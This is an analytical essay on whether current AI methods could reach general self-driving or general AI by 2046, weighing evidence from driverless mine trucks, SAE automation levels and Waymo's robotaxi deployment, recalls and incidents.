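# Whether current AI techniques could produce general self-driving or general AI within twenty years

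## The question and the argument

In a self-driving vehicle, software does some or all of the work of a human driver. By 2022, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped start Google's driverless car project in 2009, had come to think that such vehicles could handle mines and similar industrial sites but not much more. Other engineers and computer scientists have similar doubts, and some extend them to artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole. The most sceptical think today's methods will produce neither a car that can drive anywhere nor a machine that can do most human intellectual work within the next twenty years (by the end of 2046). Others expect much faster progress. The dispute is about what the methods can do, not what companies will choose to sell or what governments will allow, though the evidence often reflects all three.

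### What Levandowski said, and what he has done since

The remark about industrial sites comes from an article by Max Chafkin in Bloomberg Businessweek. The Week's *Are self-driving cars still an impossible dream?*, a digest of press comment, repeats Chafkin's explanation that Levandowski was running a start-up for autonomous dump trucks because he thought a mining site held "about as much complexity" as driverless vehicles would ever manage. The remark concerns only vehicles and is at most a judgement about the foreseeable future, with no year attached. Darrell Etherington, a journalist at TechCrunch, made the bolder forecast in the same digest, that self-driving cars would not happen in our lifetimes, after Ford and Volkswagen announced that they were winding up Argo AI, their joint driving venture.

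Landymore's *Godfather of Self-Driving Cars Says the Tech Is Going Nowhere* quotes more of Levandowski's comments to Bloomberg, most of them complaints about results. Levandowski said it would be hard to find another industry that had spent so much on research and delivered so little. He called the progress shown in demonstrations "an illusion". The article's main example was the unprotected left turn, in which a car cuts across oncoming traffic without a light to stop it. Driving software had struggled with this for years. But software may get right in 2026 a manoeuvre it got wrong in 2022, so the example is weak support for any claim about limits.

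Levandowski also had a stake in the matter. He had left Google for Uber in 2016, Google had sued Uber over trade secrets he took with him, and he faced 18 months in prison until President Donald Trump pardoned him in 2021. By the time of the article he was selling automation to mines. This doesn't make him wrong, but his opinion is best treated as testimony from an insider with unusual knowledge and a commercial interest.

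Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber, launched a company called Atoms in March 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that he was about to buy Pronto, Levandowski's firm, which automates quarry and mine trucks. The purchase went through that month, according to The Next Web's *Uber put $100m into the company that hired Anthony Levandowski* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report of 6 September 2026, in which people familiar with the plans said that Atoms was developing robotaxi technology under Levandowski and had held preliminary talks with Uber about using it on Uber's network.

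Atoms denied this. PYMNTS's *Uber Co-Founder Eyes Return to Ride-Hailing With Atoms Startup* quotes its statement more fully: the company has "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market", but Uber "can use our technology for its ridesharing business if it is helpful". The two parts of the statement are hard to reconcile, and no public evidence so far settles whether Atoms or the Financial Times is right. If the Financial Times is right, Levandowski is now working on something much more complex than a quarry, which counts somewhat against his 2022 remark. It wouldn't refute the remark, since companies can spend a great deal on products that never work, and a robotaxi that works in a few chosen cities is still a long way from a car that drives anywhere.

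### Levels of automation and the operating domain

Engineers usually describe that distance with a scale from SAE International, which writes technical standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by how a system's designers divide the driving between a person and the software, not by how well the software drives. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on at the moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 when it turns into a side street.

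| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who copes when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Software does one of the two | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Software | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
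| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Software | Software | Person, when the software asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Software | Software | Software | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Software | Software | Software | Wherever a driver could manage |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as an example of Level 2. The car keeps its lane and its distance in a freeway jam, while the driver watches the road throughout and stays ready to take control. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) illustrates Level 4 with a feature that does all the driving within a geofenced city centre, one whose boundary is marked on the software's map. If a part fails, the software must bring the vehicle to a reasonably safe stop without relying on anyone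 to step in. The older edition, SAE International (2018), illustrates Level 5 with a vehicle that takes a destination and completes the trip on public roads, whatever the starting point, route, traffic or weather.

The limited conditions in the last column are the feature's operating domain ("operational design domain" in the standards), meaning the places, roads, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed the feature. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* contrasts a feature for freeway traffic jams with one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. All the conditions have to hold at once, so a feature designed for mapped streets in dry daylight is outside its domain on those streets at night.

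How hard an automated vehicle is to build depends on where and in what conditions it has to drive, so its level number is a poor guide to difficulty. According to SAE International, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out and the course never changes. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to build.

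Level 4 self-driving, such as driverless service in one city, has to work in only some of the conditions that a competent person could manage, and that share may be very small. Level 5, or general self-driving, has to work in all of them. A company can make real progress by adding one city at a time and still cover only a small share of those conditions for a long time. The pace of early additions is also a doubtful guide to the pace of later ones, because a sensible company begins with the easy places.

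The 2018 definition of Level 5 covers any conditions that a driver could manage in the vehicle's own region of the world. It excludes white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice, where the vehicle may pull over and wait. A chart from SAE International (2021) describes Level 5 more broadly, as driving "under all conditions". General self-driving has no regional limit and means that a vehicle can drive without human help wherever and whenever a competent person could.

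Real cases can be hard to classify. Inc. Russia reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, suspended its San Francisco service ahead of forecast storms and possible floods, after talks with the city authorities. SAE's exceptions include flooded roads but not ordinary heavy rain, and the city was involved in the decision, so the pause can't simply be counted as a limit of the software.

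"Driverless" means that nobody, either in the vehicle or watching it continuously from elsewhere, is there to take over the driving. When Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put a person in the passenger seat for that purpose, so those cars were not driverless. The hundred or so cars that Waymo and Uber had in the city were, according to Fortune (2025). SAE wrote its scale for roads open to the public, which strictly excludes a closed quarry. SiliconANGLE's *Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick launches robotics venture Atoms* (2026) nevertheless describes Pronto's truck system as Level 4. The label is a fair analogy, but reaching Level 4 in a quarry is not the same achievement as reaching it in a city centre.

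### What counts as current techniques, and as general AI

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical settings, which a training process adjusts using examples. Current techniques are neural networks trained on large amounts of data, including by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and the search, tools and hand-written code that engineers now put around them. Search means trying out possible sequences of steps before choosing one.

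In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis describes three routes that people now take towards machines that can reason. The first is scaling up, which means training larger models on more data and expecting reasoning to emerge. Sifakis considers this a gamble without technical foundation. The second is hybrid systems, which join neural networks to symbolic reasoning programs that work through explicit facts and rules. The third is world models, which are networks that learn to predict how a machine's surroundings will change, so that it can weigh the consequences of an action before taking it.

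If only scaling up counts as a current technique, the sceptic's claim is fairly modest. A car that reached Level 5 in 2040 with a trained network for seeing and a rule-based program for deciding would not refute it, because the car would not have relied on scaling alone. If hybrids also count, the sceptic has to rule out every combination of parts that engineers already have, which is a far bigger claim. Sifakis is then no longer clearly on the sceptic's side, since he recommends combining neural networks with symbolic AI.

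The broad reading is better, mainly because hybrids are already in use. Sifakis's examples of hybrids include retrieval, in which a language model draws on an outside store of documents, and AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a program for geometric deduction. World models also count as current techniques, because they are trained networks. A principle that nobody has found yet does not. The boundary will probably stay unclear. Sifakis thinks the hard part of a hybrid is reliably linking what a network has learned to symbolic knowledge. If somebody solved that with one new idea and a lot of existing machinery, people could disagree about whether the result was "current".

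General AI is a looser term, and writers use it for quite different things. Here it means an AI system that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Such a system needs no body and might qualify without ever driving a car. Sifakis, however, sees the ultimate stage of AI as autonomous systems, which control complex environments with little or no human intervention. He considers assistants that answer questions only a small part of what AI could be used for. Readers who agree with him will hesitate to call a system general if it can't handle street traffic, though this may not matter to readers who judge by intellectual work.

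### The five premises

With these terms in place, the sceptical argument can be written out:

1. Driverless vehicles succeed where the site is closed, so that one operator controls who and what may enter, and where people supervise.
2. Public roads keep producing situations that nobody has listed in advance.
3. Systems that learn from data fail on unfamiliar situations, and testing cannot show them to be safe.
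4. General AI must cope with at least as much variety as driving does.
5. More data and computing will not remove these limits by 2046.

This argument is pieced together from people who hold different parts of it. Levandowski's remark supports the premise about closed sites and perhaps implies the one about public roads, but he spoke only of vehicles. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer who helped found the California PATH research programme at Berkeley, made a fuller case about roads in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*. He wrote it soon after the industry had missed its own forecasts of widespread automated driving by 2020. He expected automated driving to be feasible in the coming years only in mapped places with favourable weather, lighting and traffic, and with skilled people on call to handle cases the software could not. At the pace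 of the time, he thought, anything like nationwide service would take decades. But he was describing slow progress, in which systems master simple settings before harder ones, and that does not imply a barrier.

Sifakis comes closest to making the whole argument, because he criticises claims about both driving and general AI. He calls the forecasts of fully autonomous vehicles by 2020 completely wrong, and he rejects the idea that scale alone will bring common sense or superintelligence. But criticising scaling and proposing another design does not amount to saying that current techniques, broadly defined, will fail.

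The conclusion about cars depends on the premises about unlisted situations, learning from data and 2046. The conclusion about general AI also depends on the premise about variety. Neither strictly depends on the success of vehicles at closed sites, which serves as a contrast. If vehicles do well once an operator has removed most of the variety, then variety is a plausible cause of the trouble elsewhere.

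"Fail on unfamiliar situations" has to mean failing where a competent person would have coped, because people also crash in situations they have never met and Level 5 requires only what a competent driver can do. The claim about testing, which is half of the third premise, mainly concerns whether cars should be allowed on the road and what anyone can know about their safety. If testing can't show that a car is safe, regulators have a reason to keep it off the road, but the car may still be capable. The sceptic therefore can't use this claim alone to show that the techniques fall short.

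The fifth premise has a similar gap. It is about more data and computing, while the conclusion is about current techniques, including hybrids. A sceptic can narrow the conclusion to scaling up, or add that better combinations of existing parts will also fail, which needs its own argument. The date needs an argument too. Levandowski's remark gives no year, and Shladover extrapolated his "decades" from the pace of deployment when he wrote, so neither justifies the choice of 2046.

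## How driverless trucks work in mines

Haul trucks are the best example of driverless vehicles succeeding on closed, supervised sites. These very large dump trucks carry rock from an excavator to a crusher or waste heap, then return for more. Levandowski told ABC7 News in *From farming to mining, self-driving trucks are how humans do basic tasks* that Pronto concentrates on trucks "because the task is clear" and repeats all day. The trucks also succeed because mines put great effort into arranging the site around them.

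### One trip

In *Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining* (2020), Ishimoto and Hamada, engineers at the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi Construction Machinery, describe the company's system. Two programs run in the site office and a third runs on the truck. A trip starts when the fleet management program assigns a destination, based on where the truck is and whether it is carrying a load. An operator can choose each destination or let the program repeat a preset one. The traffic control program then turns the assignment into driving instructions, each covering a short section of road.

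The truck has a map of its route, so it doesn't need to work out where the road goes from sensor data. It estimates its position from satellite signals and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and turning. The on-board program steers to keep that position on the route. The truck stops if it strays from the route or the program detects a fault.

Driverless trucks get permission to use the road much as trains do on a railway. Hamada and Saito's *Autonomous Haulage System for Mining Rationalization* explains that only one driverless truck at a time may occupy a section. The truck can cross its section without contacting the office, and near the end it requests the next one. If another truck already holds the section where two roads merge, the office refuses the request and the truck waits. Hitachi chose this method partly to save radio capacity. Its engineers estimate that the same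 network can handle about 1.7 times as many vehicles as it could if the office had to follow every truck's position closely. Communication failures are also easy to handle, because a truck that gets no reply stops before the end of its section.

A sensor on the truck scans for obstacles, and Ishimoto and Hamada describe the truck slowing down or stopping when it detects one. A car would also need to be able to drive around obstacles, such as a badly parked van, to avoid getting stuck.

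A person still has to load the truck. The excavator's operator marks where the truck should stand, and Hitachi's system plans a route there. Australia's Mining Monthly, a trade magazine, explained in its coverage of a Queensland collision that excavators still had operators in the cab because no manufacturer had automated loading. Once loaded, the truck drives to the dump and tips the rock over an edge, onto open ground or into a crusher. Hitachi built a test site with all three arrangements at the Meandu coal mine in Queensland. It ran three real trucks there alongside simulated ones, because using the hundred or so vehicles of a large mine was impractical.

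### What the site takes out of the problem

Western Australia was an early centre of driverless haulage. A code of practice from its mining regulator, then the Department of Mines and Petroleum, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), advises mines to isolate the driverless area or manage its contact with other traffic, to control who enters, and to consider separate roads for light vehicles with drivers. The public is never admitted, and everyone who enters has been trained. The roads are also predictable, because the mine surveys them and builds them to the surface and gradient that the system's supplier specifies.

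A mine truck can also stop whenever its software can't establish that it is safe to continue. The code advises mines to design systems that shut down safely when a part fails, and lists stopping work in bad weather as one way to avoid a risk altogether. Michael Milford, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, argues in Mining3's *Adopt or develop?* that a vehicle that occasionally stops and calls a human operator is more practical in a mine than on the open road. An unnecessary stop loses the mine some production, whereas a vehicle stopped on a public road is a hazard that other drivers have to get around.

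Milford suggests that engineers might be able to train a mine vehicle on every scenario it could meet, which he thinks is nearly impossible for a city. This is probably too hopeful about mines, even closed ones. Ishimoto and Hamada point out that excavators, bulldozers and light vehicles with human drivers can share the area with driverless trucks at any time, so physical separation alone is not enough.

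Hitachi's system therefore tracks the staffed vehicles by radio. Nobody knows in advance exactly where a human driver will go, so instead of reserving sections of road for these vehicles, the traffic control program projects a buffer area ahead of each one. A screen in the cab shows the driver which sections the driverless trucks have reserved. If the buffer overlaps one of those sections, the screen displays a warning and the office sends the driverless truck an order to slow down or stop. Other safety functions are meant to work even when these controls fail. One limits the driverless truck's speed near staffed vehicles, and another lets people on site stop it remotely.

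All of this equipment depends on rules, training, signs, gates and barriers that the mine has to provide. Ishimoto and Hamada designed the truck's protections on the assumption that the mine's measures were working, and they say the system's functions can't ensure safety by themselves. This strongly supports the sceptic's premise, because it comes from engineers whose company sells the trucks.

### The people who remain

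Control-room staff choose the trucks' destinations, release new roads for use and monitor the fleet. Andrew Chaplyn, the Western Australian regulator's director of mines safety, told ATN in *WA examining autonomous truck collisions* that operators controlled the state's systems both from rooms on site and from Perth, about a thousand kilometres from the Pilbara's iron ore mines. He added that it was critical for someone to verify local conditions. Field staff drive the excavators and road machinery, maintain the trucks and recover any that have stopped. The trucks count as driverless because none of these workers continuously watches one truck in order to take over its steering, although the mine still depends heavily on people.

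Converting an existing mine is a large project. Freeport-McMoRan began converting its Bagdad mine in Arizona in 2023, and Pitts (2026) reports in the trade magazine Skillings that all 33 of its driverless trucks were running by August 2025. By then the company had built a command centre, upgraded its communications, widened roads and set up an isolated zone for the driverless fleet, while seven staffed trucks worked in a separate area. It kept more than 200 haul truck drivers employed through retraining and other jobs. The Western Australian code warns mines not to treat automation as a "plug and play" system, and notes that geologically complex deposits may be hard to mine with automation.

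### When the map and the ground disagree

Regulators' reports show how much depends on the staff. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision during a night shift. A control-room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver didn't know that the truck was about to turn across his path. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it couldn't stop in time. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged. The separation system included a screen in the cart for following the truck's path, but it didn't give the driver the information in time. The regulator also criticised how the mine planned and assigned roads in the control system.

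DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the same regulator under another name, describes a near miss caused more by a misunderstanding than by the software. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff assumed that the trucks had lost contact and sent two operators to board them and drive them away. The trucks still had contact, but they had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost it and the system was keeping a protective bubble around those vehicles. As the operators approached, somebody deactivated the last of those vehicles in the control system. The bubble disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns twice and set off to finish their last command. One operator got into a cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

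The trucks had not detected that people were about to board, and the operators had not looked at the lights that show which mode a truck is in. DMIRS also noted that staff could override functions meant as critical safety controls. The incident suggests that stopping is not always enough to make a mine truck safe, because somebody eventually has to approach it and needs to know why it stopped.

Weather caused a collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine in 2019. According to ATN, an unloaded driverless truck lost traction as a storm passed and slid at about 14 km/h into the path of a loaded one travelling at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The mine relied on people to keep the trucks within their operating domain, and BHP told the regulator that the weather had come on too suddenly for it to apply its speed restrictions.

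Australia's Mining Monthly reports that a driverless truck collided with an excavator at Goonyella in Queensland. The state's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate told mines to review how they restart after a communications outage.

These reports describe single events and give no rates, so they don't show whether driverless trucks crash more or less often than trucks with drivers. The 2015 code of practice had already listed as hazards skidding, the approach to a failed machine, and an intersection that exists in the software but not on the ground. The skid at Jimblebar and the near miss with the two operators came years later. A mine's main hazards can therefore be listed in a short document, though listing them doesn't prevent every accident. Sceptics claim that nobody could write an equivalent list for public roads.

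### How many trucks there are

Figures on autonomous trucks in mining usually come from the data company GlobalData. Its *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 at surface mines in July 2026. Mining Technology gives the company's figures for the two previous years.

| Date | World | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
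| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

The count for 2026 includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which are equipped for driverless work but may still have a person at the wheel. It is therefore an upper limit on the driverless trucks that GlobalData knows of, and the true number could be much lower. China accounts for about 95% of the past year's growth. Some of that growth may come from better counting, since *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) quotes David Kurtz, GlobalData's head of mining research, on a rapid rise in the number "identified" in China.

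In 2025 Mining Technology reported a forecast of close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, but GlobalData's count passed that figure within a year.

Komatsu introduced the first commercial driverless truck system in 2008. Komatsu (2026) announced in April that it had commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck in the largest size class, a machine with a 290-tonne payload at Nevada Gold Mines. Komatsu (2024) had put its total at just over 700 in February 2024. Some of the 1,000 may no longer be in service. The company says its customers have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes with the system, far more than a demonstration would involve.

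Most mining equipment still has a driver. Robarts reports that driverless, driverless-ready and remotely driven machines made up about 4.2% of the main types of mining equipment in late 2025, although driverless and driverless-ready trucks made up well over 10% of Australia's haul trucks. He attributes the slow start after 2008 to high capital costs, poor connectivity, the difficulty of fitting the systems to older equipment, and uncertain returns, especially for smaller mines. So slow adoption is weak evidence of a technical limit, even on sites that suit the technology well.

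### Pronto's cameras

The older systems are based on replaying a recorded route. *Vehicle Control of Unmanned Dump Trucks* (1992) describes trucks that a person first drove along the route once. The on-board memory stored the path as a series of points, and microprocessors then steered the truck along those points repeatedly. Hitachi's version adds central traffic control and can generate routes itself, but the truck still follows a path fixed before it sets off.

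Pronto built its product around cameras, which it fits to a quarry's existing trucks. Its finance chief, Christian Kurasek, told Equipment Finance News that the company used no radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) because those sensors are expensive and fragile and complicate the software (*Pronto deploys autonomous haulage at Heidelberg quarry*). Komatsu now offers Pronto's technology for its own quarry-sized trucks (Thorpe, 2025, *Komatsu Partners with Pronto to Bring Autonomous Dump Trucks to Quarries*).

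The main site so far is Heidelberg Materials' limestone quarry at Lake Bridgeport, Texas. Pronto (2026) says a mixed fleet of Caterpillar and Komatsu trucks moved more than two million tons there in eight months without drivers, or roughly 8,000 tons a day. Cameras are only one way to automate a quarry. Caterpillar reports that its driverless trucks have hauled a million tons at Luck Stone's Bull Run quarry, where it supplied a full set of its technology and helped integrate it into the site.

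The most useful thing to know about Pronto for the wider argument would be how easily its system can move to a new quarry. In April 2026 the company announced that it would install the system at two more Heidelberg quarries, in Indiana and Texas, during the rest of the year. Levandowski said it could adapt to different geology and ways of working in "a fraction of the time" that older systems need, but he gave no number of days or weeks, so this is only a sales claim. Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret, because setting up a new site also involves fitting hardware and training staff. A short setup time could reflect fast installation rather than software that copes well with unfamiliar ground.

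Pronto has also moved away from relying on cameras alone. It bought SafeAI, a firm that used several kinds of sensor, and Power Progress' *Pronto.ai acquires SafeAI* describes a plan to offer a camera-only system for customers who want low cost and quick installation, alongside a more expensive multi-sensor one. In February 2026 Pronto launched two versions that add lidar and radar, according to North American Mining's *Pronto releases AHS Editions autonomous haulage group* (2026). EVMagz reports that the company considers cameras good enough for quarry trucks, but thinks bigger trucks in deep pits have to detect things from further away and keep working in dust, fog and snow. Levandowski compared stopping a 100-ton truck in a Texas quarry with stopping a 400-ton one in a Chilean blizzard. Closing a site keeps strangers away from the trucks, but evidently bad weather and the trucks' momentum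 are harder to deal with.

### What the mines prove

The sceptic's premise about closed sites is sound, but it is very weak evidence about what a trained network could learn to do. Komatsu's first commercial trucks were at work several years before trained neural networks became the dominant method in computer vision. The success of systems built on satellite positions, stored routes and permissions mostly shows what a company can achieve when it controls the site. A truck that needs an office to approve each stretch of road can't drive across a city, but that limit comes from the truck's design.

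Pronto's trucks are closer to the techniques in dispute, since they depend on interpreting camera images. But their record comes from sites where an operator controls who enters, so it doesn't show whether the software could work without that control. Mines also give the software little practice with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, because a well-run mine keeps them away from its trucks. *Self-driving vehicles* (Milford, Anthony and Scheirer, 2020) identifies dealing with these road users as a key unsolved problem. Evidence about whether learned driving works outside closed sites has to come from vehicles on roads that their operators don't control.

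## Driverless taxis and trucks on chosen public roads

Waymo's taxis now supply most of that evidence. They carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, in ordinary traffic among pedestrians, cyclists and drivers whom the company hasn't trained and can't keep out. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). So Levandowski's remark about mines was wrong, at least if he meant it literally. It was already doubtful in 2022, when Waymo was running taxis without drivers in the suburbs of Phoenix. But Waymo chooses the streets and does a lot of work on them before it carries passengers there.

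### How a Waymo car drives

Before Waymo starts service in an area, human-driven cars scan the streets, and the company turns the scans into a three-dimensional map of lanes, kerbs, crossings, signs and traffic lights. In service, a car locates itself by matching what its sensors detect against this map, a method much more precise than satellite positioning alone. Unlike a mine truck's map, which contains the path the truck will follow, Waymo's map shows only permanent features, so the software has to find everything that moves or has changed.

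The cars use cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras pick up colours, signs and signals, while lidar measures shapes and distances, even in the dark. Radar measures how fast things are approaching and works better than either in rain and fog. Trained networks combine the readings into a picture of the surroundings that includes each object's type, position and speed.

In an unprotected left turn, for example, the map supplies the lane that the car has to reach, and the sensors detect an oncoming van and a cyclist behind it. The software predicts several possible paths for each of them and estimates how likely each path is, since the van may go straight or turn. The planning software then compares the car's options, such as turning now, creeping forward or waiting, based on the risk of a collision, the traffic rules and the progress of the trip. The system repeats this process many times a second,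 so the plan can change if the van brakes. Waymo has been moving towards larger networks that cover several of these steps at once, but its engineers still set some of the priorities, and several of the failures described below come from those priorities.

If the software can't find a safe way to continue, the car pulls over or stops where it is. It may send a question to remote staff and wait for an answer. If that doesn't help, someone has to collect the car.

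### How a new city opens

Waymo first maps a city's streets and tests its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). It then tests them with an empty driver's seat, usually with employees as passengers. Next, it invites a limited number of people from the public, adds more over time, and finally lets anyone with the app order a ride.

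Waymo took almost eleven months to go from announcing its plans for Tampa, in November 2025, to opening the service there to everybody, on 14 October 2026. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, dates the launch to 1 September. A new country takes longer, since Waymo has only begun preparing in Toronto and hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028.

California requires more steps. Before a company may apply to deploy cars, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The DMV judges whether the cars are safe enough for the roads in their operating domain. The California Public Utilities Commission then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. The dates below come from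 the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Area | Waymo applied to the Commission | Approval | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 | 6 weeks |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 | 8 weeks |
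| Further parts of Northern and Southern California | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6½ months |

These waits are weak evidence about the software. The DMV had approved the most recent expansion in November 2025, and the Commission's staff spent part of 2026 asking how Waymo would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars and look after riders during a major disruption. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, but the staff ruled that road safety was the DMV's responsibility. Waymo was carrying public riders in San Diego 18 days after the Commission's approval, so the wait for the permit had probably delayed its service there.

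### Growth since 2024

Waymo's paid rides grew fivefold from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, then doubled to 500,000 by March 2026. The most exact figure the company has published since then is "over half a million trips each week", from a November statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch article, gives a similar number for a service that now covers 15 markets. Waymo will miss its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026 unless the true figure is far above the published one.

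California's figures are more precise because companies must report their rides there to the Commission. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts the spring peak at 330,400 rides a week, in April. Rides fell to about 315,000 a week in June and averaged around 288,000 in July and August, while Waymo's cars were mostly off the freeways, then recovered to about 357,000 in September. That is 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April. Growth in California has slowed sharply, though it hasn't stopped. The state accounted for roughly two thirds of Waymo's rides in the spring, so the national total has probably risen only modestly too, though the new cities may have added more rides than outsiders can see.

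A slowdown in Waymo's rides doesn't show a limit of the technique, because the company may be short of cars or customers. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a Semafor report that the company had about 4,000 cars in October and wanted 8,000 by the end of the year. The operating domain is a better guide to what the software can do.

### Where the cars don't go

Each driverless taxi service covers a limited area. A passenger who lands at Las Vegas's main airport can take a Waymo car anywhere in a 24-square-mile zone, which is a small part of the metropolitan area. Access to airports depends mostly on permission. Waymo (2026) told the Commission that airport authorities usually set the terms of access through permits and contracts, and that it could serve five airports in California.

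Bad weather limits what the system itself can do. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The software therefore responded badly to a hazard that the sensors had detected.

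As an interim remedy, Waymo shrank its cars' operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This was a sensible precaution, but it didn't make the cars better at dealing with water. In May the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, and SFist (2026) reported that some of its cars had been driving into flooded areas. SAE's exception for flooded roads doesn't cover a vehicle that continues into the water.

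There is much less evidence about how driverless cars perform in snow. Waymo's published safety analysis reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but it covers only Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, none of which has snowy winters. Denver has snowy winters, but Waymo carried its first public riders there only in September 2026.

Freeways were the biggest recent addition to the domain, and Waymo has now withdrawn from them twice. It began freeway rides in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 and resumed them during the summer. On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*,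 Associated Press).

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and showing its stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for such buses and then moved off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a new method, released in August, for predicting what other road users intended to do. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new method, the software sometimes inferred that the waiting car was blocking the bus, so the car drove past to get out of its way.

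The cars had detected the bus, and the software contained one reason to stop for it and another to get out of its way, but nobody had properly settled which should take priority. This had worked until an improvement elsewhere in the software changed how the cars behaved, and the change then reached the whole fleet. Police issued 12 citations, though there were no collisions. Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November, about six weeks after the first known case, and every car had it within two weeks of that date.

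The correction didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

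This time the software was unsure what it was seeing, which is partly a failure of perception, but a person made the decisive mistake. People also often break this rule, as the other five vehicles show. Even so, a competent driver would have recognised the bus without asking anyone. The radio station Talk1370 reported another case in Austin on 25 March, and the safety board added it to its investigation.

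### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited until they did.

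On an ordinary day this delays a car by a few moments. According to the company's filing, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and at around 5 p.m. their requests began to arrive much faster than usual. The staff fell behind, and cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion on streets already in disorder. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

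Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Waymo pointed out that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing, somebody had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases. The summary also mistakenly refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, about twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

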